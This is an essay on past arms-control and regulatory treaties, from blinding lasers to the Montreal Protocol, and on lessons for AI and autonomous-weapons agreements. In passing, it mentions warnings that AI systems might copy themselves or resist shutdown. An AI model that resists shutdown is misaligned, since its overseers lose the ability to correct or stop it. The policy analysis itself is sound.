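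Perry's phrase became the core of the protocol, but governments disagreed about its meaning. The Americans said it covered a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. France took it to mean a laser made only for blinding, and Britain preferred the word "primarily". The Red Cross persuaded them to state the American reading explicitly. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) therefore covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

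The test is what a laser was designed to do, so a tank's range-finder stays lawful even if it blinds an enemy gunner who looks into the beam. A laser that burns out a missile's sensor is also lawful. A capability test, like the one the CCW's expert group adopted for autonomous weapons in September 2026, would have covered many of these devices, and the protocol would probably have lost American support. The design test leaves some cases unclear. Doswald-Beck pointed out that a laser aimed at binoculars does nothing to the binoculars but blinds the person holding them, and she argued that no state could honestly call the blinding incidental.

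Supporters gave up a good deal to get the ban on blinding laser weapons. Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which nobody had time to negotiate. An earlier draft would have banned any use of lasers to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers with range-finders would face war crimes charges, so the final text requires states only to take "all feasible precautions". A few governments worked out that wording in private and presented it to the others as the only version possible. Austria did secure a ban on transfers, which several states had thought too complicated to negotiate.

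The 1995 negotiations on blinding lasers resembled those in Geneva in 2026, with private drafting, a deadline and a few reluctant military powers, but the 1995 text kept its central prohibition. The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. In a statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed in battle. No army has since admitted to using a purpose-built blinding laser. This is encouraging, although the protocol let armies keep every laser they considered essential.

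### Biological weapons, 1972

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons, and warned that separating the two might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States supported Britain, arguing that a biological treaty should not have to wait because many states kept chemical weapons to deter attack and would not give them up without reliable assurance that their rivals would too. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally, before any treaty required it.

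The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons in March 1971, and it and the United States submitted identical drafts that August. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* records that the General Assembly commended the convention by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate. China took no part in the negotiations and called the convention a "sham".

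Britain's draft had expressly prohibited the use of biological weapons and let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints of use, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1971). The final convention sends complaints to the Security Council instead, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) says the negotiators also deleted on-site verification and a ban on research. The minister mentioned neither deletion, so Leitenberg may be describing the complaints procedure too generously.

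Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, notes that the convention does not comprehensively define the banned agents and relies instead on type, quantity and purpose. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not the tonnes that only an attack would need. This wording also covers organisms engineered after 1972. It is weak because someone has to judge what an agent is for, and the convention provides no inspectors to find out.

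The Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, around the time of the General Assembly's vote. According to Leitenberg, the programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. Some were reserve factories that, if ordered, could together have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year. Western governments got detailed information only when the director of a major facility defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow up to 15 times to end the programme, but Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

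Without inspections, Soviet officials could not easily confirm that the Americans had stopped either. After Nixon's announcement, while the US was negotiating a treaty that relied on trust, its agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision.

States later tried to add verification, and from 1995 they negotiated a protocol with declarations and site visits. By 2001 the draft had grown to 343 pages, full of square brackets marking disputed text. The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with 218 pages of proposed compromises. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the whole approach. He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He argued that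 even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information, but would put company secrets and defensive research at risk.

Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake". The talks collapsed that summer, although they might have failed anyway, because one delegation, quoted by Mahley, wanted parties to dissolve their export controls once the protocol took effect. A new working group has been discussing how to strengthen the convention since 2022. Its August 2026 session adopted only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and its last session is due to start on 7 December.

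### Chemical weapons, 1993

The biological convention obliged its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and those talks took another two decades. In 1984 the United States proposed a complete ban with inspections of almost any site at short notice. The Soviet Union resisted until 1987. Once it had agreed, Western governments began to worry that inspections would expose their own military secrets. China, India, Pakistan, Iran and other developing countries feared that rivals would use inspections to spy on or harass them, and several Arab states did not want to give up chemical weapons while Israel had nuclear ones.

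The main concession was "managed access", which lets a state under inspection cover equipment, log off computers and limit which rooms inspectors enter, provided it makes a reasonable effort to answer their concerns in other ways. Governments and chemical companies held trial inspections at industrial and military sites before the treaty was finished. These trials let negotiators correct the procedures and made the idea of inspection less alarming.

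A ban on chemical weapons was also easier to verify by inspection than a ban on biological ones. Mahley explained in 2001 that the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons have legitimate uses, but for economic reasons only a small number of plants make them. These plants need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. If inspectors find such a plant that a country has not declared, the omission is itself suspicious.

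The politics had changed as well. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s had reminded governments what chemical weapons did. As the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop producing them and destroy most of their stocks, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up the American claim to a right to retaliate with them. Chemical companies accepted inspections partly to protect their reputation and exports. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, as does the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

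The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it defines the weapons by purpose, so the ban can cover a newly invented poison. It also lists particular chemicals, and the lists determine what companies must declare and how often inspectors visit. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare.

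Any party can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member executive council vote to stop it. As with the WTO's rule on trade rulings, blocking action requires broad support. In the convention's first 25 years, however, no state requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a government that accuses a rival looks foolish if inspectors find nothing.

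The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. Few disarmament agreements have eliminated so much of a weapon that armies already had.

Violations continued, however. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The treaty's investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent to poison a former spy, Sergei Skripal, in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. Inspectors identified the poison in both cases, but their findings carried no automatic penalty. Apart from American-led missile strikes, which the treaty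 did not provide for, Syria's main penalty was the suspension of its voting rights in 2021. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the chance of detection, p, was high, but the penalty, L, was low.

### Human cloning, 2005

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding UN treaty against reproductive cloning, which means implanting a cloned embryo so that a baby is born. They left out research cloning, in which scientists take stem cells from the embryo and never implant it. Both governments already banned research cloning at home, but they thought a narrow treaty could pass quickly and prepare the way for harder questions, according to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group.

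The resistance came from governments that wanted a broader ban. The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and others believed that destroying a cloned embryo took a human life, and that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply that research cloning was acceptable. By late 2002 about 40 countries wanted to prohibit both. Britain, China, Singapore, Belgium and others refused to outlaw research that might produce medical treatments.

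In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone debate on a human cloning treaty for two years. The motion passed in committee by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The vote ended any realistic chance of a treaty. A year later Italy proposed a non-binding declaration in place of both sides' treaty proposals.

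That concession did not settle the dispute, because the declaration still referred to protecting "human life". Belgium tried to delete one paragraph containing the phrase but lost by 57 votes to 48, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, which meant that about 44 percent of the UN's members voted for it.

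The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) asks governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Nigeria saw this as a step towards a total ban, while South Africa thought the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that countries could continue their research. Norway and Canada had prohibited both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home but voted against the declaration, Norway because it lacked consensus. According to the United Nations, Singapore's delegate complained that other states had "hijacked" an initiative on which everyone agreed.

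Britain said the declaration would not affect its research. In 2008 an expert group at UNESCO recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning. The group withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and revived it in 2010, but UNESCO abandoned the subject in 2011 without a decision. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, found more support for a ban in 2015 but no practical progress.

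Underdal's law does not explain this result well, because the most ambitious states turned down a treaty against reproductive cloning that the least ambitious would have accepted. Majority voting did not produce a treaty either, because it let each side try to defeat the other on research cloning.

### The conditions that recur

| | Blinding lasers | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Human cloning |
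|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Yes, once other lasers were safe | In American eyes, but not in Soviet ones | Falling by 1990 | No military use |
| Narrow definition | Yes, by designed purpose | No, a whole class | No, a whole class, with lists for inspectors | At first, then all forms |
| Early timing | Yes, just before sales began | No, both superpowers had programmes | No, after decades of use | Yes, before any confirmed birth |
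| Visible breach | Partly, from injuries and sales | Rarely | Often, from plants and victims | Partly, from a birth |
| Great-power support | Yes, from September 1995 | From the US and USSR, but not China | Yes | For the aim, but not for one treaty |

No successful ban fully met all five conditions, and the proposed cloning ban failed despite meeting several. Great-power support probably matters most. All three weapons bans had it by the time states adopted them, while the cloning treaty failed even though it had no military opponents. Four cases cannot prove this, especially since a historian could easily find other successes and failures.

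**Military value.** Perry could give up blinding lasers because armies kept the lasers they needed for aiming. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would similarly still allow missile defences and many anti-tank weapons, but attacking soldiers is a much larger part of war than blinding them. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches is closer to the laser case, since most nuclear states see little benefit in such control. The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning, though, because the Soviet Union built more biological weapons even though the United States considered them dispensable.

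The protocol on blinding laser weapons bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind. That definition works because engineers build a laser for a particular task, and its power, optics and sales leaflet help to show what that task is. It would also work for an app made to undress people in photographs. But it would miss a general-purpose model, which may be very good at surveillance or at helping to make a weapon without being specifically designed for either. A ban that defined the offence by purpose, as the biological and chemical weapons conventions do, would cover such models, but breaches would be harder to prove.

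Some campaigners may fear that a ban on weapons that target people would legitimise all other autonomous weapons, much as supporters of the wider cloning ban feared that a narrow one would legitimise research on embryos. The cloning debate shows the danger of widening the definition to address this fear. A clause stating that leaving something out of the treaty does not imply approval of it might help, but only if the objectors are willing to accept a partial ban.

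About a decade ago, Human Rights Watch urged CCW states to treat the laser protocol as a precedent for banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone used them. That argument is weaker now that more than a billion people use AI and Pakistan has reported the use of autonomous munitions in combat. States can still ban something they have deployed, as they did with chemical weapons, but that ban was very expensive, and both main owners were ready to give the weapons up.

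A proposal can also come too early. Governments ignored Sweden's 1986 proposal to ban blinding lasers because the weapons sounded like science fiction. They paid attention in 1995 because two companies were about to sell them. Warnings about AI systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown have met similar disbelief. The best time to propose a ban may be after a convincing demonstration but before armies and companies depend on the technology, and with AI that period could be very short.

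Mahley's comparison of chemistry and biology applies well to AI. Training a frontier model resembles making chemical weapons because it needs large, unusual facilities and supplies from a few companies. Using a finished model is more like biology because it can happen in any of thousands of ordinary buildings. Trial inspections of data centres could test managed access before a treaty exists, as trial inspections did in the chemical industry. But a breach may be harder to see in AI, since permitted and forbidden training can use the same chips in the same way, whereas a chemical inspector can identify a nerve agent from a sample.

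The comparison between chemical weapons and AI fails most clearly because AI models are easy to copy. Inspectors could watch 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents being destroyed, and a state that changed its mind would have needed years to replace them. Inspectors who watched a state delete a model could not rule out another copy, since one fits on a few disks. An AI treaty could therefore verify the removal of chips much more convincingly than the removal of an existing model.

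Chemical companies also had less at stake than AI companies do. They earned their money from plastics, medicines and pesticides, so the main burden of a nerve gas ban for them was inspections. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

**Great-power support.** The United States moved from outright opposition to a ban on lasers to support for one in under nine months, so American opposition to a ban need not be permanent. Congress and campaigners pressed for the change, but Perry also had a definition that the armed forces could accept. Before each of the three weapons bans, the United States had adopted a national policy of giving up at least part of what the treaty would prohibit, which made it easier for American diplomats to ask other countries to do the same. The spoken understanding between Trump and Xi on human control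 of military decisions could become such a policy if either government put it in writing.

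## What weak agreements achieve and what they cost

States obey most of the treaties they join. In the early 1990s several scholars, among them the American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that punishment had little to do with this. They thought most violations happened because the wording was unclear, governments lacked the means to comply, or circumstances had changed. They recommended clearer procedures, technical help and openness instead of sanctions.

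In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that a good compliance record is weak evidence of cooperation. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at 15 of their concerts and at 15 in a district that kept its music budget. Both counts are low, so she decides that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra with little rehearsal time can choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

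Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. A 5 percent cut will hold if each country can threaten two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

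Arms control fits this pattern fairly well. The SALT II agreement of 1979 let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both had planned. Countries cheated more on the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which demanded more of them. It limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga displaced nearly 36,000. Downs and colleagues concede that the START treaty cut nuclear warheads by 40 percent without formal penalties, but they point out that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows how many warheads it would have kept without a treaty.

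The military AI declaration from A Coruña will probably score very well on a simple count of compliance, because it only invites governments to "consider" risk assessments.

### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examined what treaties changed instead of whether states obeyed them. A search of 24,096 records found 224 quantitative studies, 82 of which gave enough detail for their results to be combined. Those 82 studies supplied 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

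The researchers compared results from studies of subjects as different as tariffs and torture by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A Z-statistic shows how clearly a study detected an effect, but not how large the effect was. A study with four times as much data will typically produce twice the Z-statistic for the same effect.

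Trade and finance treaties had a significant effect in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, two of the researchers, reports that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The summary concludes that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

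That advice rests on very few cases. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the finding depends on two environmental treaties, which may have worked for other reasons. The review includes no security treaty with an enforcement mechanism, although security treaties are the most similar to a ban on autonomous weapons. According to Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, trade treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. Koremenos (2011) found that an agreement without penalties can still be meaningful, since states may have informal ways to enforce it.

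Treaties from smaller negotiating forums did better. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that consensus talks weaken a text as more countries join, which is consistent with Underdal's law. But Poirier told Nautilus that small groups may simply be more like-minded to begin with.

The human rights results have a measurement problem. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) argues that the organisations that monitor abuses have become stricter over time, which hides real improvement. Suppose a country has 100 cases of torture in one year and monitors find half of them. Twenty years later it has 80 cases and monitors find three-quarters. The recorded number has risen from 50 to 60, even though torture has fallen by a fifth. When the data are corrected for rising standards, states that ratify human rights treaties have better records than states that don't. The Journalist's Resource explains that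 this could mean that the treaties help, that better governments are more likely to ratify, or both.

The 2022 review seems to have drawn no direct published rebuttal, but its worst result, which associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, deserves particular caution. Every UN member except the United States has ratified that convention, so researchers have almost no other countries to compare its parties with. Case studies tend to be more positive than statistical ones, according to *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties*, because they can follow how local activists use a treaty. Researchers may also be more likely to notice a treaty that activists used than one that everybody ignored.

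The review covers treaties, so it does not measure what declarations or voluntary codes achieve. Its findings are still a good reason not to assume that an AI agreement will change anything just because many states sign it.

### Agreements that change little

The most obvious drawback of diluting an agreement is that governments carry on as before. In 2010 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a voluntary code discouraging the active recruitment of doctors and nurses from poorer countries that are short of them. Eleven months later, researchers asked informed people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about its effects. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* repeated the exercise after four years. Both times, most respondents reported no significant change in recruitment policy or regulation as a direct result of the code.

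That study draws on earlier research into what makes health agreements effective. Governments need their own reason to comply, an institution has to promote compliance or penalise non-compliance, and a well-funded coalition has to keep pressing for action. A hospital short of nurses has a strong reason to ignore the code, and an air force that wants drones that can work through jamming has a similarly strong reason to ignore a voluntary rule on autonomous weapons.

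Defenders of weak texts answer that they create regular meetings and produce data. In *Information and International Agreements*, a study of nearly 200 treaties, Raustiala (2010) notes that a lack of information about how states perform is often a major barrier to cooperation. A government that refuses to ban an AI system may agree to report its accidents, and a few years of reports could strengthen the case for a ban. But the WHO code also calls for government reports, and the 2022 review found no benefit from transparency alone, so data seem to help mainly when somebody can act on them.

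### Vague wording and general wording

A diluted text also gives governments more room to interpret their duties in their own favour. The effect is hard to measure because negotiators usually use their weakest wording for the most burdensome duties. If a state ignores such a duty, the cause could be the wording or the burden.

In Good Authority, Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram describe an unusual case that separates the two. In 1991 a handful of practitioners drafted the Paris Principles, a set of standards for national human rights institutions, in a couple of days. The General Assembly adopted them in a non-binding resolution in 1993, and governments never had a chance to weaken the text. Some provisions use "shall" and others "may", but without the usual bargaining over which duties get which word.

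Linos and Pegram checked 22 provisions in more than 100 national institutions. Firm wording raised the chance that a country would adopt a provision from 55 to 74 percent, while with weak wording the chance stayed the same or fell. Chile left out the power to hear individual complaints, and its minister argued that the principles did not make it indispensable. Some authoritarian governments used the weak provisions to set up institutions with as few powers as possible.

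The study suggests that a non-binding text can change what governments do, which is encouraging for a declaration on AI. But it also suggests that soft wording on a difficult subject may be no better than silence, and occasionally worse. The chair of the autonomous weapons talks reasoned similarly in September when he deleted a paragraph on manufacture and transfer instead of changing "shall" to "should".

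Precise wording also has a drawback, because it can become outdated as technology changes. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) distinguishes two kinds of imprecision. A vague rule has unclear boundaries, while a general rule covers a broad category. "Appropriate human involvement" is vague, since any army can decide what is appropriate. "Weapons that target people" is general, and it would cover a design nobody has thought of yet.

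Canfil tested the idea in a writing contest with 450 professionals in national security law. Each wrote legal advice on whether a treaty covered an imaginary technology. Canfil randomly varied how precise the treaty was, how new the technology was and whether the client government wanted a permissive answer. The lawyers tended to agree more when the treaty's wording was general, even when the technology was unprecedented and their clients' interests diverged.

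One of his historical examples is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, about 350 words long, which banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. It had no inspectors, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Yet its wording was general enough to apply to chemicals developed over the next five decades. When the United States used a strong tear gas in Vietnam, American officials argued that the protocol did not cover it. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the protocol covered every chemical agent of warfare, and in 1975 President Ford gave up the first use of tear gas in war, except for some defensive purposes.

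Canfil contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 200 pages long, which states had to amend to cover the Russian nerve agents known as novichok. This contrast is a little too sharp, because the convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so using novichok as a weapon was already illegal. The amendment only added the chemicals to the convention's lists. Still, changing those lists required Russia's cooperation, while others could read the Geneva Protocol broadly without asking the United States.

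Shared terms are a real achievement of a weak text if they are general. The expert group's new definition of an autonomous weapon, which is based on what the weapon can do, may outlast the rest of its 2026 report.

### Time

Talks also take years, and armies and companies keep deploying the technology in the meantime. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and the new mandate allows two more years. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Guterres and the president of the Red Cross repeated an appeal for binding rules they had first made three years earlier, warning that "the risks have intensified".

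In the meantime, Mother Jones reported, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have come to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to the target. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties that the UN counted in the first half of 2026. Only some of those drones were even partly autonomous, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented most of this harm. But the ICRC argued in its appeal to CCW states that once armies have autonomous weapons in large numbers, the risks will be "far harder to contain".

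Ongoing talks can also give other lawmakers a reason not to regulate a subject, as when the EU exempted military AI from its AI Act.

A strong treaty also takes years and may fail at the end, so weak texts are not to blame for all the lost time. In the meantime, a weak agreement can support national laws. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's packaging rules before an international tribunal, Uruguay defended them partly by citing the WHO's tobacco convention, and won in 2016. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls the convention "of paramount importance" in that defence. An AI company could bring a similar claim against a small country that banned its product, and a UN text naming the banned practice would help the country's lawyers. UNESCO's sentence on social scoring might be specific enough to help, but a promise to promote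 trustworthy AI would not be.

### Credit for signing

Signing a weak agreement lets a government look responsible without changing anything. Down To Earth reports that the studies in the 2022 review gave contradictory results for the Convention against Torture. One found that signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that torture was more likely. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that authoritarian governments may sign such treaties for immediate political advantage, knowing that signing will have few consequences. The New Delhi summit's declaration on AI offered a similar advantage and required almost nothing of the governments that signed it.

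Richard Lennane, an adviser to the Red Cross, is more hopeful about what treaties do. He argued that they work by setting norms, or shared expectations about how states should behave. His argument appeared in a Washington Post report of 26 September 2026 on how the United States and Russia had weakened the autonomous weapons text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarised that report. If Lennane is right, an agreement without inspectors can still stigmatise a weapon, so that generals hesitate to order it, banks hesitate to finance it, and governments that use it feel obliged to deny it.

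The timing of treaty effects gives this argument some support. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman wrote that studies measuring from ratification found much smaller effects than those measuring from signature, and studies measuring from a treaty's entry into force found none. He and his colleagues think attention and social pressure during the negotiations may matter more than the legal obligation. Another explanation is that governments sign when they are already improving, so studies credit the treaty with a change that began before it.

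A norm also has to refer to conduct that people can recognise. People can condemn a weapon that hunts human beings and, given the evidence, could tell whether an army had one. But a government accused of failing to apply "control and human judgment" can reply that its engineers applied both. The deletions in Geneva therefore weaken Lennane's case for this text, even if he is right about treaties in general.

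### A floor or a ceiling

Once states have adopted a sentence by consensus, it is the easiest one to adopt again. A delegate who wants more has to persuade everyone to go beyond it, and any opponent can quote it as text that everyone has already accepted. Waibel observes in *A Theory of Boilerplate in International Agreements* that settled language can be efficient and make the law more certain, but may have "a dark side". In private contracts, standard clauses often favour the company that wrote them. The equivalent in diplomacy is a weak compromise that its original opponents can defend for decades. One example is the 2021 passage on humanitarian law that the UN cyber group fell back on in 2025.

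The same habit protects what states have gained. A government that regrets accepting a requirement for human judgment will find it hard to remove that requirement from later texts. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes policymakers disagreeing about which effect is stronger, with some fearing that modest rules will prevent better ones.

The dispute depends on how long states would take to strengthen a weak rule, compared with how long they would have to hold out for a strict one. Suppose a strict rule would do 100 units of good a year and a weak one 50. States can hold out and get the strict rule after *n* years, or accept the weak one now and strengthen it fully after *k* years. Over a long period of *T* years, holding out is worth 100(*T* − *n*). Starting with the weak rule is worth 50*k* + 100(*T* − *k*), or 100*T* − 50*k*, which is better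 whenever *k* is less than 2*n*. If holding out would take five years, the weak rule is the better choice as long as states fully strengthen it in less than ten.

If the weak text does only 10 units of good a year, it has to become strict within about five and a half years to be worth accepting. If it does no good, it is worth accepting only if it brings the strict rule sooner. But any text that does some good is better than none if holding out would never produce the strict rule. People who disagree about accepting a weak AI agreement may therefore agree about its content and differ only in how long they expect a better one to take.

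States did strengthen the tobacco convention, but slowly. They adopted it in 2003 and added a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which took effect in 2018. The 2015 Paris climate agreement relies on repeated national pledges, each of which should go further than the last. Slaughter (2015) called its legal weaknesses its "greatest strengths" as a model for governing the world. Repeated pledges suit emissions, which a country can cut by a few percent at a time. They suit red lines less well, because a state that promises not to let machines make nuclear launch decisions breaks that promise even if it hands over 40 percent fewer of them.

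### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that saved the ozone layer is the best evidence that a modest agreement can become a strict one. The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. States took another 18 years to agree to phase out CFCs completely within a few years.

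| Agreement | CFC use allowed in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | No limit; states agreed to cooperate on research |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1986 level from mid-1989, 80 percent of it from mid-1993, 50 percent from mid-1998 |
| London changes, 1990 | 50 percent from 1995, 15 percent from 1997, none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen changes, 1992 | 25 percent from 1994, none from 1996 |

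The Montreal Protocol's 1987 schedule would have let an industrial country use nearly five times its annual 1986 consumption of CFCs between the start of 1994 and the end of 2000. The 1992 schedule allowed half of one year's consumption over the same period, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. States have now phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

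Downs and colleagues use the 1987 Montreal Protocol as an example of a shallow treaty, citing economists who found that it mostly codified cuts that polluting countries were already prepared to make. That shallow start makes the later history more encouraging, because the treaty became much deeper. But although the first text required little, it was already binding, and it named five CFCs and set a percentage and a date for each cut, so negotiators who wanted more only had to change the numbers.

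**Scientific findings** gave governments the reason to change them. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting. In early March 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The protocol requires parties to reassess its controls at least every four years on the basis of expert reports. Selin and Selin (2026) note that many environmental treaties have similar reviews, which rely heavily on scientific and technical information.

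Substitutes made the cuts affordable. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The first cuts created that market, and companies with substitutes to sell had less reason to defend the old products. Some of the early substitutes also damaged ozone or warmed the climate, so states had to control those too, most recently in an amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016.

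Trade restrictions made it expensive to stay outside the Montreal Protocol. From 1990, parties could not import the listed CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later restrictions covered products such as refrigerators. A company in a non-member country could still make CFCs, but it was losing its foreign customers.

Funding brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol. They had stayed out in 1987 because they saw little reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In London in 1990, states created a fund to cover the added costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

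The treaty also had an unusual procedure for changes. Parties can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list without a new round of ratifications. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide for everyone, provided it meets further conditions on which parties it includes. In practice they have kept to consensus. The possibility of a vote still changes the talks, because a state that blocks consensus knows the others can call a vote.

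Outsiders could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, a method that cannot reveal forbidden uses of AI. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

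### Two texts that stayed weak

The WHO recruitment code had one of these features. States called it a "dynamic text" that they should update when necessary, and they asked the World Health Assembly to review it periodically. But countries that recruited foreign nurses lost nothing by ignoring the code, and training more of their own was slow and expensive. Reviews could show that little had happened without giving anyone a reason to act.

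The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons has not changed since 1980, despite well-known gaps. It covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. White phosphorus smoke shells are therefore outside the definition, even though they can burn people to the bone. The protocol is also stricter about air-dropped bombs than about ground-fired shells. Campaigners have asked for years for both gaps to be closed, but any change needs consensus, so the states that benefit from the gaps can block it.

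Consensus is only part of the explanation, since the same group of states tightened its rules on landmines in 1996. By then mines were injuring thousands of civilians a year, often long after a war had ended, and campaigners were demanding a complete ban. States have never been under that much pressure over the protocol on incendiary weapons.

| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | WHO recruitment code, 2010 | Incendiary weapons protocol, 1980 |
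|---|---|---|---|
| Firm duty that states can adjust | Yes, a percentage and a date | No | Firm in parts, but nothing to adjust by degrees |
| Information on what states do | Annual figures and air samples | Reports by governments | No regular figures on use |
| Expert review on fixed dates | Yes | Periodic review | Political conferences only |
| Change without everyone's consent | Yes, for listed chemicals | Possible by vote, but still voluntary | No |
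| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade | None | Some criticism |
| Affordable alternative | Yes, within a few years | Slow and expensive | Yes, for most military purposes |

### What makes a text easier to strengthen

A firm and adjustable duty seems the most useful feature in the table to secure at the start, because later negotiators can then argue about a number instead of the principle. For example, they could cut the deadline for developers to report serious AI incidents from 30 days to 10, or extend a rule covering five dangerous capabilities to eight. A clause asking states to "take appropriate measures" contains no specific requirement that they could tighten.

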